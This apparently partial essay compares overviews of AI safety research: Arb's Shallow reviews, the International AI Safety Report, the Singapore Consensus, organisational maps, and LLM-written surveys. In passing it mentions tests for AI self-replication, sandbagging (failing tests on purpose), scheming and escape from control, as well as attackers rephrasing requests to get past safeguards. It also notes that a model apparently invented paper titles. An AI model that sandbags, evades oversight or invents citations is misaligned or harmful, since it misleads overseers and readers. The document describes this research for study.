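Arb Research's series began in 2023 with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, in which Gavin complained that there was no common knowledge of what everyone was doing, or of what they had abandoned and why. Unlike Larks, he and his colleagues were not mainly trying to direct donations. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* states that it does not comment on quality.

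Most entries in the Shallow reviews have the same fields. The table summarises the 2025 entry on self-replication tests.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Summary | Test whether AI agents can obtain their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), secure computing power and copy themselves |
| Theory of change | Such agents might be impossible to shut down, so developers need to know when a model becomes capable of this |
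| General approach | Study of behaviour |
| Target case | Worst case |
| Problems addressed | An AI system might escape from containment, or seek power as a means to other goals |
| Some names | Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and others |
| Critiques | A link on sandbagging |
| Funded by | The UK government |
| Estimated FTEs | 10–20 |
| Outputs | 3 |

A theory of change explains how the work is supposed to make AI safer. The target case is how hard the agenda's supporters seem to expect alignment to be. FTEs are full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. The critique is presumably that a model could fail the test on purpose to hide its ability to copy itself.

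Sometimes the compilers have to supply a theory of change themselves. Iterative alignment, their term for improving models by adjusting their outputs, is common at large AI companies but has no leader or manifesto. So the compilers wrote out the assumptions they thought someone relying on it would have to make, such as that deception will be hard for models and that their thoughts will be fairly easy to read. In 2024 they labelled this theory of change "imputed". The 2025 edition gives much the same list in quotation marks, without the label or a named speaker, so a newcomer could mistake it for the researchers' own description of their work.

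The critiques field can also mislead, since an empty field doesn't mean that experts are satisfied with an agenda. Arb Research looked for critiques by following links and citations to each agenda's work and by searching manually. It found few technical critiques and thought it had probably missed many.

FTE estimates are approximate because they rely on public information, and the ranges are often wide. For research on making openly released models harder to misuse, the 2025 range is 10 to 100. For iterative alignment, the estimate was about 1,000 in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024 and more than 500 "in some sense" in 2025. The compilers probably changed whom they counted, since it's unlikely that half of the researchers left in a year.

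Adding up the estimates increases the uncertainty. The 2025 edition has separate entries for tests of situational awareness, hidden messages, deception, scheming, sandbagging and self-replication. The low estimates for these six entries add up to 111 FTEs and the high estimates to 290. Some researchers, such as Mary Phuong and David Lindner, appear in more than one entry, so even the low total could be too high if the compilers counted all of a person's time under each.

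In 2024, the compilers also listed funding that organisations had publicly announced for 2023 and 2024, such as $74,000 for Simplex, a small interpretability group, and more than $10 million for FAR AI, a larger research organisation. For big agendas with many funders, they could only guess, with entries such as "Millions?". They stopped collecting these figures in 2025.

One entry in the 2023 edition shows why funding is hard to track. A researcher wrote that the review credited him with $68,000, although the funder had turned him down and he had received nothing. The figure came from a real grant recommendation, which Gavin suggested another organisation had published before the funder was ready. The researcher later heard that he would get a grant after all, because a donor had added money.

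The compilers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025, which isn't enough time to read the work. The 2025 entry on sparse autoencoders lists 44 outputs, so two hours would allow less than three minutes for each, even with no time spent on names, funders and critiques. Large entries may have received more time than average. By comparison, someone who commented on the 2023 edition had spent about 100 hours on each of three detailed critiques of other people's agendas.

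### How the compilers find and filter work

In 2024, the compilers started from the previous year's list and added papers from arXiv and machine learning conferences. They also collected every post on the Alignment Forum and reviewed the top 100 by novelty and karma (a score based on readers' votes). They included whatever seemed relevant to them, a criterion they called "vibes". Other people can't repeat this selection as they could one based on a systematic reviewer's rules, but it let the compilers include work that no search string would have matched.

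For 2025, they set out to cover work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. They searched arXiv and the Alignment Forum, and went through posts about AI on LessWrong (a related discussion site), a year of Twitter posts and several conference pages. They also used collections of links by four other people, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. These collections save time, but the review is more likely to miss work that is little discussed among their compilers.

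The compilers first collected links by hand. When they had about 300 and the number was growing fast, they built software to collect more. A language model extracted details such as titles from each page, removed links that seemed irrelevant and suggested an agenda for the rest. The compilers gave it one simple task at a time and checked the results. Because it still missed relevant work, they loosened the filter and reclassified by hand everything that passed.

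They call this a full manual pass, but possibly nobody looked at the links that the looser filter had removed. Because Arb Research published the code and about 3,300 candidate links, someone else could estimate how many relevant links were lost. For example, if the filter removed 2,000 links and a reader found that 10 of a random 200 belonged in the review, this would suggest that about 100 relevant links were missing.

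The compilers then sought outside review. Ten friends read a draft of about 80 pages, and then the compilers asked 50 researchers for a quick check. They don't report how many of the 50 replied. They thank 34 people by name for various kinds of help, among them Neel Nanda, Mary Phuong and Steve Byrnes, whose own work is in the list. Researchers whose work is listed are likely to notice a missing paper or a wrong description, but they have less reason to point out a missing critique of their work.

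The compilers also have a financial connection to the field, which they disclose at the start. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the 2025 edition and is listed in it as a funder of many agendas. Because the compilers don't rank agendas, they have fewer opportunities than Larks had to favour a funder's grantees, but they still decide what to include and which critiques to link.

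### How much of the growth is real?

The 2025 edition gives two figures for the number of links in the review, about 800 in the introduction and about 700 in the methods section. It also gives two figures for the number of candidates, "2000+" in the methods section and about 3,300 elsewhere. Shallow Review's *Methodology* (2025), a page on the review's website, repeats all four figures without explaining the differences. The lower figures may come from an earlier stage of the work.

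The compilers appear to have accepted 35% of candidates if 700 of 2,000 got in, but 24% if 800 of 3,300 did. Neither figure is a true acceptance rate, because they also added many links by hand. Some works are also listed more than once. In the entry on attacking models to find their weaknesses, which lists 57 outputs, the study *Agentic Misalignment* and the auditing tool Petri each appear twice.

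The 2023 edition had about 200 links. If the number had then grown by 20% a year, the compilers' estimate for the field as a whole, there would have been

200 × 1.2² = 288

in 2025, not 800. The field's growth would then explain only 88 of the 600 additional links, and the other 512, or 85%, would come from looking harder. Using the lower total of 700 links makes little difference, because looking harder would still explain 82% of the increase.

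This calculation depends on the 20% estimate, and the compilers don't say what it measures or where it comes from. If it refers to the number of researchers, the number of papers could be growing much faster. The forum post *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted 9 safety papers at three machine learning conferences in 2019 and 954 in 2026, an average increase of about 95% a year. At that rate, 200 links would have become about 760 in two years without any extra searching.

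The conference figure probably exaggerates the growth in the kind of work the compilers sought, because it starts from only nine papers and leaves out forum posts. The compilers' methods also changed greatly between 2023 and 2025, so more thorough searching probably explains a large part of the increase. To find out how much, someone could run the 2025 search on work published in 2023 and count the relevant links it finds.

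A longer list can also give a false impression of progress. One reader told the compilers not to publish the 2024 edition for this reason. They disagreed, but warned in the introduction that the list was "an exercise in quantity" and that activity was not the same as progress.

### Errors and corrections

All three editions invited readers to report mistakes, and the compilers often acted on reports in the comments. The 2023 edition listed an estimate of 3 to 6 full-time employees for Vanessa Kosoy's project on a mathematical theory of learning agents, which had about two and another major contributor. In 2024, the compilers left out Steven Byrnes's research on human social instincts, which had been in the previous edition, and restored it after he pointed this out in a comment.

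This kind of correction works best for people who read the forum, because an academic who doesn't know the list exists won't complain about being left out. A reader of the 2023 edition pointed out that the compilers had overlooked 16 projects by university teams with grants from the US National Science Foundation. Gavin replied that only one of the researchers seemed to be doing work relevant to AGI, and the reader disagreed. The 2024 edition did include an entry for the grant programme.

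Some mistakes carried over from one edition to the next. In 2023, a reader reported that the review had listed a comment by Nate Soares as a critique of an agenda called guaranteed safe AI, when the comment was a summary of it. Soares had described the comment as an attempt to restate the idea. The 2024 edition still listed the link among the critiques, and the reader posted the correction again. Reusing last year's list saves work, but it also repeats old errors unless someone checks the comments.

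The most serious known error is in the 2025 entry on AE Studio, a company that looks for promising but neglected alignment ideas. A reader from the company found that the entry contained three invented titles, including "Learning Representations of Alignment". The web address of an invented critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", contained the words "example-critique", apparently a placeholder that no one had replaced.

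The compilers corrected the entry. The forum version now has the three titles that the reader supplied, and its critiques field is empty. The website version, Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, also has the correct titles and no critique. Neither entry mentions the change, so someone who copied the false titles earlier would have to look through the comments to learn about it.

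Another reader asked how much AI had helped to write the review. The compilers replied that they had written it all themselves, apart from the uses of language models they had described, which included extracting details from web pages and formatting the final text. A model could have invented the titles at either stage. The reader who found the error wondered how many other entries had the same problem. Two rounds of outside review had missed the error, perhaps because none of the reviewers knew AE Studio's work. A simple program could look for similar mistakes by comparing each listed title with the title on the linked page.

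The compilers expect the field to eventually become too large for them to list in such detail by hand, even with help from language models. In a comment on the 2025 edition, one of them wrote that they were considering updating the review in real time instead of once a year. Neither a real-time version nor a 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but the 2025 edition did not come out until 17 December.

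## Reports by international panels of experts

Experts on an international panel work under a mandate from governments or conference organisers, who also choose many of the members. They circulate drafts for several rounds of comment, and the final text has to be acceptable to people with different employers, nationalities and opinions, whereas people who compile an annual list need only agree among themselves.

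What a panel can say depends on its rule for settling disputes. Suppose that each of 100 participants could veto a statement, and that each independently had a 1% chance of objecting. The statement would survive with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If each of 100 experts independently had a 5% chance of objecting to a statement, the probability of unanimous acceptance would be 0.6%, even though about 95 would accept it. Under a two-thirds majority rule, the statement would almost certainly pass. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed two-thirds votes as a fallback for the United Nations' new panel on AI, along with notes of dissent. That panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, claimed "broad consensus" in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) and did not expect anyone to endorse every point.

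### The International AI Safety Report

At a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a report, and its AI Safety Institute provided the secretariat. Each country invited to the summit could nominate a member of an Expert Advisory Panel.

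Under rules published in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio appoints the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. He and the secretariat try to get the advisory panel to agree, but if they fail, he decides, and members who disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports line by line. Bengio's report is therefore more like a very large survey with official reviewers than a negotiated text.

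The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025 with 96 contributors. According to the UK government's web page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), industry and governments had no influence over the content, but it also mentions "valuable input" from industry leaders. Presumably companies could comment but had no veto. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, reviewed the next edition.

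Bengio and his lead writers published two shorter Key Updates later in 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The second update (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management. The number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, but it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked.

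Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second full edition to "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable general-purpose systems. The first edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The second left these out, partly because the UN panel was expected to consider broader concerns.

Their verdict on technical safeguards is that they are improving but still have significant limitations. Attackers now find it harder to get harmful answers, but can sometimes still do so by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend using several safeguards together, an approach called defence in depth. If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their failures are independent, all three will miss

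0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

But if the same rephrasing gets past all three, their failures aren't independent, and the combined figure could be as high as 10%. Testing each safeguard separately can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

Roel Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the first edition for concentrating on technical ways to reduce risk. It argues that safety needs a different framing because those methods are weak, as the edition itself reports. Dobbe later informally reviewed the second edition, in which technical safeguards take up 12 of about 50 pages on risk management, and the section on organisational practices, such as incident reporting, is slightly longer.

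Neither edition has a formal scale for evidence like that of the IPCC, which attaches labels such as "high confidence" to its findings. The 2024 rules allow sources that have not passed peer review, but require writers to choose good ones and acknowledge their limitations. In the second edition, an asterisk marks many references to companies' own work, including the documents for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The writers also describe the evidence in words, calling it robust for harms from AI-generated media, for example, while the evidence for some future risks comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Each section lists gaps in the evidence. These descriptions are informative, but readers can't easily use them to compare the strength of findings in different chapters.

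The rules also require writers to report where and why experts disagree. The first edition does this for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It reports that experts broadly agree current systems could not cause this but disagree about the next several years. Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. A policymaker would also want to know how many experts hold each opinion, but a panel can't find that out by exchanging drafts.

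### Two editions of the Singapore Consensus

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, summarises what is known and makes no policy recommendations. Participants in the Singapore meetings used it as a starting point for setting research priorities.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) began as a draft that a planning committee prepared from the *International AI Safety Report* and 13 other sources. These included the overviews by Anwar, Ji, Slattery and their colleagues, so the Singapore list isn't independent of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed a similar process, but it refers only to "recent research prioritisation frameworks" without listing them. Neither edition explains how the writers resolved conflicting comments or which proposals they rejected.

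| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April | 18–19 May |
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Committee | 8 members | 14 members |
| Main areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same, plus societal resilience |
| Headings in only one edition | Measurement science, model editing, model organisms, corrigibility and agent foundations, containment | Open-weight models, AI agents, interactions between agents, institutions for agents |
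| Supplements | None | Note on policy areas, companion report on agents |

Many of the additions reflect changes in AI. By 2026, companies were widely deploying agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were by then an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The companion report gives ten principles for managing agents, including "interruptibility", which partly replaces the dropped 2025 section on off-switches.

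The reasons for the other deletions are harder to find. In 2025, the writers called model organisms important and cited the count by Delaney and colleagues as evidence that researchers were neglecting them. The 2026 edition has no section on them, and the writers don't explain why. The introduction to its chapter on development still lists model editing as a topic, but the section is missing. The writers may have lost some topics when they reorganised the text.

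Changes in who attended could also explain some of the differences between the editions. Researchers from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed only to the second edition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long associated with corrigibility and agent foundations, had a contributor in 2025 but none in 2026, when the heading on those subjects disappeared. However, attendance can't be the whole explanation, because Redwood Research also had a contributor only in 2025, and the second edition still recommends research on Redwood's main subject, the control of untrusted AI systems.

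The panel's assessment of mechanistic interpretability changed between the two editions. The 2025 edition said that it "uniquely" allowed researchers to assess what happens inside a model, but the 2026 edition called it unclear how much unique practical value the methods had, if any. This change fits Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

The reports' assessment of safeguards for open-weight models became more specific. The 2025 edition reports that people could often undo protections with dozens of steps of fine-tuning (further training). The 2026 edition reports that the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge withstand several hundred steps, which is still not many for a determined attacker. It also cites a study in which researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's original training data. The resulting model was more than ten times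 as resistant to relearning the material as models protected by methods applied after training.

Each topic in the 2026 edition begins with notes headed "Updates", "Advantages" and "Challenges". These help readers see what has changed, but they don't grade the evidence. For example, the advantage listed for verification with quantitative guarantees is what the methods could achieve if they succeed, while the advantage listed for monitoring is that the methods are already simple, useful and common.

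The second edition shows less of the disagreement about loss of control. The 2025 edition stated that experts did not agree on how likely it was and quoted the three opinions from Bengio's report. The corresponding section in 2026 still says that current capabilities are insufficient for loss of control, but it omits the range of opinion about the future. It adds that there are "credible fears" that some systems will soon become like an invasive species in cyberspace.

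Experts still disagreed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' responses. The experts' median estimates of harm mostly clustered around "substantial", but they differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. An expert who put that probability at 1% and one who put it at 20% could both choose "substantial" as the most representative outcome. The experts disagreed more about risks that have no historical base rates, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

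### From research topics to policy areas

The 2026 edition opens with a note that connects research to seven policy areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. For biological and chemical security, for example, the writers recommend four kinds of work:

- "uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker compared with having no model;
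- shared filters to keep information about weapons out of training data;
- ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so that it is hard to restore;
- screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

An official responsible for biosecurity can use this list without learning how researchers classify safety methods. The note also shows which methods could help with several problems. For example, filtering training data appears under biological security, child safety and open-weight models.

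But the note leaves out much of the main report. None of its entries refers to the sections on interpretability, quantitative verification, truthfulness, or cooperation between agents. These topics may matter to all seven areas, but it is harder to say which official should pay for them. A government that used only the note to allocate research money would probably favour work with an obvious application over basic research.

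### What agreement is worth

The strongest argument for panel reports is political. Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that, as with climate change, countries need a shared understanding of the science before they can act together. The members of Bengio's advisory panel are supposed to promote its findings in their own countries, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) presents the report and names Australia's representative. The Singapore contributors include staff of government safety institutes in Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and researchers from leading Chinese and American companies. An official can cite reports like these without seeming to take one country's or company's side.

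This legitimacy has limits. The United States, home to several of the companies with the most capable models, is not among the 29 countries listed as having nominees on the advisory panel for the 2026 report. Many American researchers contributed, but as individuals. The Singapore Consensus also acknowledges that it was drafted in English and that some parts of the world had no representatives.

A report with more than 100 contributors also has less independent support than readers might assume, because the reports share some of their leaders and writers. Bengio chairs one of the reports, sits on the committee for the other, and co-chairs the UN panel. Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper coordinated the writing of both Singapore editions and worked on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. But the contributors hold a wide range of views. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed a public statement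 on the risk of extinction from AI, was a senior adviser to that report, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has argued against equating AI safety with existential risk, was one of its writers. A statement accepted by people who differ this much is probably not just the opinion of one faction.

Panels agree more easily on established topics. Both Singapore drafts began with existing agendas, and participants who know little about an unusual proposal have little reason to defend it. The second edition still includes some young lines of research, such as using methods from psychology to study language models, but it warns that this work may never be reliable enough to verify that a system is safe. A panel can therefore include a speculative topic if it describes the uncertainty, but it may still leave out a topic that no participant supports.

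A more serious problem for funders is the lack of a ranking. The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* called for research areas that are "broadly agreed to be valuable, and prioritised". Participants can agree that 30 topics are valuable without agreeing which should get the next million dollars. The 2026 text reports a high level of agreement on priorities but concedes that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise them.

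The executive summary calls three groups of priorities critical: preventing and withstanding misuse, making open-weight models safer, and developing evaluations and controls for systems that resist oversight. The policy note is supposed to contain the most urgent directions, but it lists about 35, plus five that apply to every area. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) called the first edition a living document and invited further views, so later editions could be more selective.

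Voting on research topics may not produce a ranking, because majority preferences can be circular. A Delphi study avoids this by asking for ratings, and it can report how widely they vary. But the experts in the 2026 study rated risks by how dangerous they seemed, without considering the cost of reducing them. A funder would also need estimates of how much each line of research could reduce a risk for a given amount of money.

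## Visual maps and directories of organisations

Directories of organisations help people who have already chosen a research topic, such as funders looking for projects to fund and students looking for a mentor. Each organisation has an entry, usually a sentence or two and a link, and visual maps arrange these entries in a picture. Most directories and maps cover funders, training programmes, blogs and podcasts as well as research groups, but few summarise the research findings.

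### AISafety.world and its successor

People were mapping organisations concerned with existential risk more than ten years ago. Turchin's *The map of x-risk-preventing organizations, people and internet resources* reviews three earlier attempts before presenting a new map. Many links in the oldest, from 2012–2013, had already stopped working. Turchin thought Andrew Critch's 2015 map was the most useful, but complained that it ignored organisations with a different view of the risks, even though they wanted to prevent the same catastrophes.

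AISafety.world, a map of the AI safety field, came out in spring 2023. A forum user called Hamish made it, and the nonprofit Nonlinear paid for it through a bounty. Hamish's announcement, *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, explains that the entries came from a public spreadsheet, where anyone could comment to correct or add one. Visitors could hover over an item to read a description and click to open its website. When a reader asked about future funding, Hamish knew of no plans.

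The replacement map opened in April 2025 on AISafety.com, a site of directories run largely by volunteers. *AISafety.com*, the post introducing the site, explains that it is meant as an entry point for newcomers, because people who wanted to contribute often had trouble finding the right resources. *Map of AI Safety v2* (Robertson, 2025) announced 16 categories, each with its own area on the map. Searchable cards below the map give the same information. There is also a graveyard for discontinued projects.

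Readers can propose corrections in comments or through a feedback form. Four days after the launch, one asked whether the team had deliberately left out Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. Robertson replied the same day that the omission was an oversight and added Tarbell to the map. Unlike the old map, the new one launched without a spreadsheet for readers to look through, as its makers were still considering whether to link to the underlying data.

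### What the map contains

On 25 March 2026 the map had 312 entries. Some have several categories, and the table counts each entry under the first category on its card.

| Category | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and education | 40 | BlueDot Impact |
| Empirical research | 34 | Redwood Research |
| Funding | 33 | Coefficient Giving |
| Governance | 31 | European AI Office |
| Research support | 25 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
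| Conceptual research | 23 | Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Blog | 20 | Cold Takes |
| Strategy | 19 | Forethought |
| Advocacy | 16 | PauseAI |
| Resource | 15 | LessWrong |
| Career support | 12 | 80,000 Hours Job Board |
| Video | 12 | Rational Animations |
| Capabilities research | 9 | OpenAI |
| Newsletter | 9 | Import AI |
| Forecasting | 8 | Metaculus |
| Podcast | 6 | Dwarkesh Podcast |

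Empirical and conceptual research together account for 57 entries, or 18%. Counting every entry with either label anywhere on its card raises the total to 66, or 21%.

These are shares of entries, not of organisations, people or money. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has four entries, for a job board, an article, a podcast and a video channel. AISafety.com has six, for itself and its directories and guides. OpenAI and the independent researcher John Wentworth have one each.

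*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 620 FTEs worked on technical AI safety in 2025. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes*, by a contractor who spent several weeks in spring 2026 estimating headcounts and spending for MATS, shows why such estimates are difficult. One funder held senior positions at four organisations, so a careless count would include them four times. Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers, has an ordinary entry on the AISafety.com map, but only an estimated 10–25% of its money and effort goes to people working on AI risk.

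The contractor's figures also show how much organisations in the same category can differ in size. Two of the governance entries have cards of about the same length, but Americans for Responsible Innovation had 34 employees and probably spent more than $20 million a year, while the China AI Safety & Development Association, a network of existing institutions, had no staff and almost no budget.

### What a picture implies

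People are used to position and area meaning something on a map. A large region can therefore look important, and two neighbours can look related in a way that neighbours in an alphabetical list don't, even if the designer was only trying to fit everything in.

Training and education has more entries than empirical research, so it needs more room on the map, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the field puts more effort into teaching than into experiments. The training entries include Leaf, an online fellowship for teenagers, and many programmes that last two or three months, while a single research entry may represent a large permanent team.

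Closeness on the map can also mislead, because five groups that share an agenda fall into three categories. Shallow Review lists the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic under the control agenda, the study of how to get useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to subvert their safeguards. The map lists the institute only under governance, although the institute's card mentions research and testing. It lists Redwood under empirical research, and the three companies' cards put capabilities research first.

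Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI share their first category with xAI and DeepSeek, which according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* "basically don't have safety teams". The cards of the first three also have the label "empirical research", which the other two lack. Someone who looks only at which companies are in the capabilities area would miss this difference.

A better designer couldn't entirely solve this problem. On a flat page, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another. Shallow Review names four organisations under character training, which means shaping the persona of a language model: TruthfulAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Suppose all four were equally related. The most even way to draw them is as the corners of a square. If each side has length 1, each diagonal has length

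√(1² + 1²) = √2 ≈ 1.41,

so two of the six pairs would look 41% farther apart than the other four. With hundreds of entries, the distortion would usually be much worse.

Someone would also have to measure the relationships between organisations to map them accurately. Turchin relied on public information and acknowledged that it didn't show how the organisations were connected. Most of the cooperation seemed to be in AI safety, but outsiders could see little of its structure.

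The order of the cards may imply a ranking. In March 2026 the cards for groups whose only category was empirical research went through the alphabet three times, first from Conjecture to Redwood Research, then from Apollo Research to TruthfulAI, and finally from Aether to Transluce. The funding cards had a similar pattern. The cards seem to be sorted into tiers, although Robertson's announcement doesn't mention any. If the tiers reflect importance, it is surprising that EquiStamp, which provides engineering services to researchers, is in the first and LawZero, which develops a research direction led by Yoshua Bengio, is in the third.

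Ought is in the second group and is described on its card as a "product-driven research lab", but it now seems closer to a funder. It transferred most of its staff to a new company, Elicit, in September 2023. According to a comment on the contractor's notes, Ought has about $8 million from selling its shares in Elicit and recently made a large donation to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong.

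### Maps for other purposes

A map's purpose affects which organisations it includes and how it groups them. AISafety.com focuses on preventing human extinction from AI, according to its home page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*. Mapping AI's *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, a 2026 project still in a test version, covers people and organisations that could influence American AI policy. Safety and alignment groups are one of its 12 categories. Others include trade unions, investors, chip companies, legislators and groups concerned with bias and rights, such as AI Now, which has no entry on the AISafety.com map.

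The policy map puts the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Redwood Research together under safety and alignment. On the AISafety.com map, MIRI's first category is governance, ARC's is conceptual research and Redwood's is empirical research. The policy map's grouping may be enough for a congressional aide who needs to know only that all three worry about advanced AI, but a student looking for a supervisor needs to know what each one does.

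The policy map's makers also have a political aim. Mapping AI's *About* describes the map as the foundation for a coordinated policy agenda ahead of 2028, organised around how the benefits of AI are distributed. Bloomberg Government has also built a map of influence on AI policy, which its *Mapping the Main Power Players in AI Policy* (2026) introduces with an emphasis on companies, lobbyists and money.

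Unlike AISafety.com, Mapping AI tries to record opinions. It scores each person or organisation on regulation, on when AGI will arrive and on how dangerous AI is. The scores are weighted averages of what contributors submit, and an organisation's account of itself counts for more than an outsider's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for regulation runs from 1 to 5 and that a company's own answer has three times the weight of anyone else's. If the company rates itself 4 and two outsiders rate it 1, its score is

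(3 × 4 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 2.8,

compared with 2 if all three answers counted equally. The company may know its own position best, but it may also want to look more supportive of regulation than its lobbying suggests. A score of 2.8 looks like a moderate position, although nobody described the company as moderate. Publishing the range of answers beside the average would reveal the disagreement.

People can also use a map in ways its makers didn't plan. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Map of AI Safety v2* pointed out that AI Panic, a newsletter critical of the field, had used the map the day before. The newsletter's author, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, regards fear of extinction from AI as a panic promoted by a few wealthy donors. Techdirt's *2024* (2024) presents this argument and describes an "ecosystem" of hundreds of organisations built with $1.6 billion from effective altruism, a movement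 that tries to do as much good as possible.

The map's 312 entries include DeepSeek, the European AI Office and a partnership of 44 countries, and their presence on it doesn't mean that they share a donor or a belief about extinction. A critic would need grant records to show that a few people pay for the field, and a supporter can't use the map as proof of a large, united movement either.

### Mapping the work that is needed

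A map of organisations can't show problems that no organisation works on. *Mapping AI safety orgs to threat models*, a forum post, asks whether anyone has matched organisations to the ways AI could go wrong, such as misuse or deceptive alignment, so that funders can see the gaps. It suggests combining the AISafety.com map with a classification such as the AI Risk Repository.

A diagram posted on the Effective Altruism Forum shows the work that people do or should do to make AI safe, and how the parts are linked. Its maker had spent 6 to 12 months getting to know the field and wanted to help others find bottlenecks, but had not yet looked for any themselves. Atlas Computing, which is listed on the AISafety.com map, looks for problems that nobody has taken on and tries to start organisations to work on them.

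A map of needed work requires more judgement than a directory. Suppose a compiler lists ten dangers and finds eight organisations working on misuse and none on collusion between AI agents. Collusion looks neglected, but a team at a large company may be studying it without having its own entry, and the eight organisations may be tiny. Interpretability might help with most of the ten dangers, so the compiler would have to decide how many times to count it. Mistakes are also harder to correct than in a directory, where an omitted organisation or its supporters can write in, as Tarbell's could. There is no such group to report a danger that the compiler never thought of.

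### What a newcomer can learn about active agendas

A newcomer can use the AISafety.com map to find a course, a possible funder or a research group to contact. Some cards also describe the organisation's research. Timaeus, for example, uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how training data shapes a model's behaviour, and Geodesic Research works on monitoring models' written reasoning.

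But a card usually doesn't show how many people are working on an agenda or whether they have published anything recently. The contractor who counted organisations for MATS found many websites that contained only a statement of the problem, a call to action and contact details. Legal Safety Lab's website looked like this, although the contractor had heard that the organisation might be working quietly. The Alliance for Secure AI Action seemed similar at first, but it had nine staff and regularly published opinion pieces. The two organisations' cards on the map don't show this difference.

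The graveyard covers projects that have ended, but an organisation can drop an agenda and stay open. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* dates the end of MIRI's agent foundations work to 2024. MIRI's entry on the map mentions its move to policy but still has conceptual research as its third category. Other groups on the map, including Orthogonal and Dovetail, still describe agent foundations or closely related mathematics as their subject, so the agenda has continued outside MIRI. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025, but the company's two-sentence card doesn't mention the change.

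The map is therefore more useful for finding groups than as evidence of current research. Shallow Review mentions the map's cards among other efforts to map the field. A newcomer who finds an interesting group on the map can look for it in the review's lists of agendas and papers, which run to 30 November 2025, and then check the group's website for anything newer.

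## Surveys written by language models and arXiv's response

A newcomer who can't find a recent overview of a topic can ask a language model to write one. People who compile overviews use models for parts of the work, such as drafting wiki pages or sorting links for the 2025 Shallow review, where a model may have invented several titles. Survey-writing systems do nearly all of the work, from the search to the reference list. They have made surveys so easy to produce that arXiv, the preprint server where much AI research first appears, has tightened its rules.

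### How the systems work

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow*, describe the steps that most systems follow:

1. The user enters a topic of a few words, and the system retrieves a large collection of papers.
2. The system divides the papers into groups, because the model can't process them all at once.
3. The model drafts an outline for each group and merges the drafts.
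4. For each section of the outline, the system retrieves more papers, and the model writes the text and cites them.
5. The model revises the whole survey to make it more consistent.

An early mistake can affect every later step. If someone asks for a survey on "sandbagging" and the first search misses papers that call it "strategic underperformance", the outline may have no place for them. Zhang, Cui and colleagues therefore built IterSurvey to search repeatedly. It summarises each paper's contributions, methods and findings on a card, revises the outline as it works through the cards, then proposes new search terms for topics the outline doesn't yet cover. It consults 1,000 to 1,200 papers before it starts writing.

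IterSurvey's database contains 680,000 computer science papers from arXiv but no forum posts, which a survey of AI safety would need.

### Finding papers and organising them

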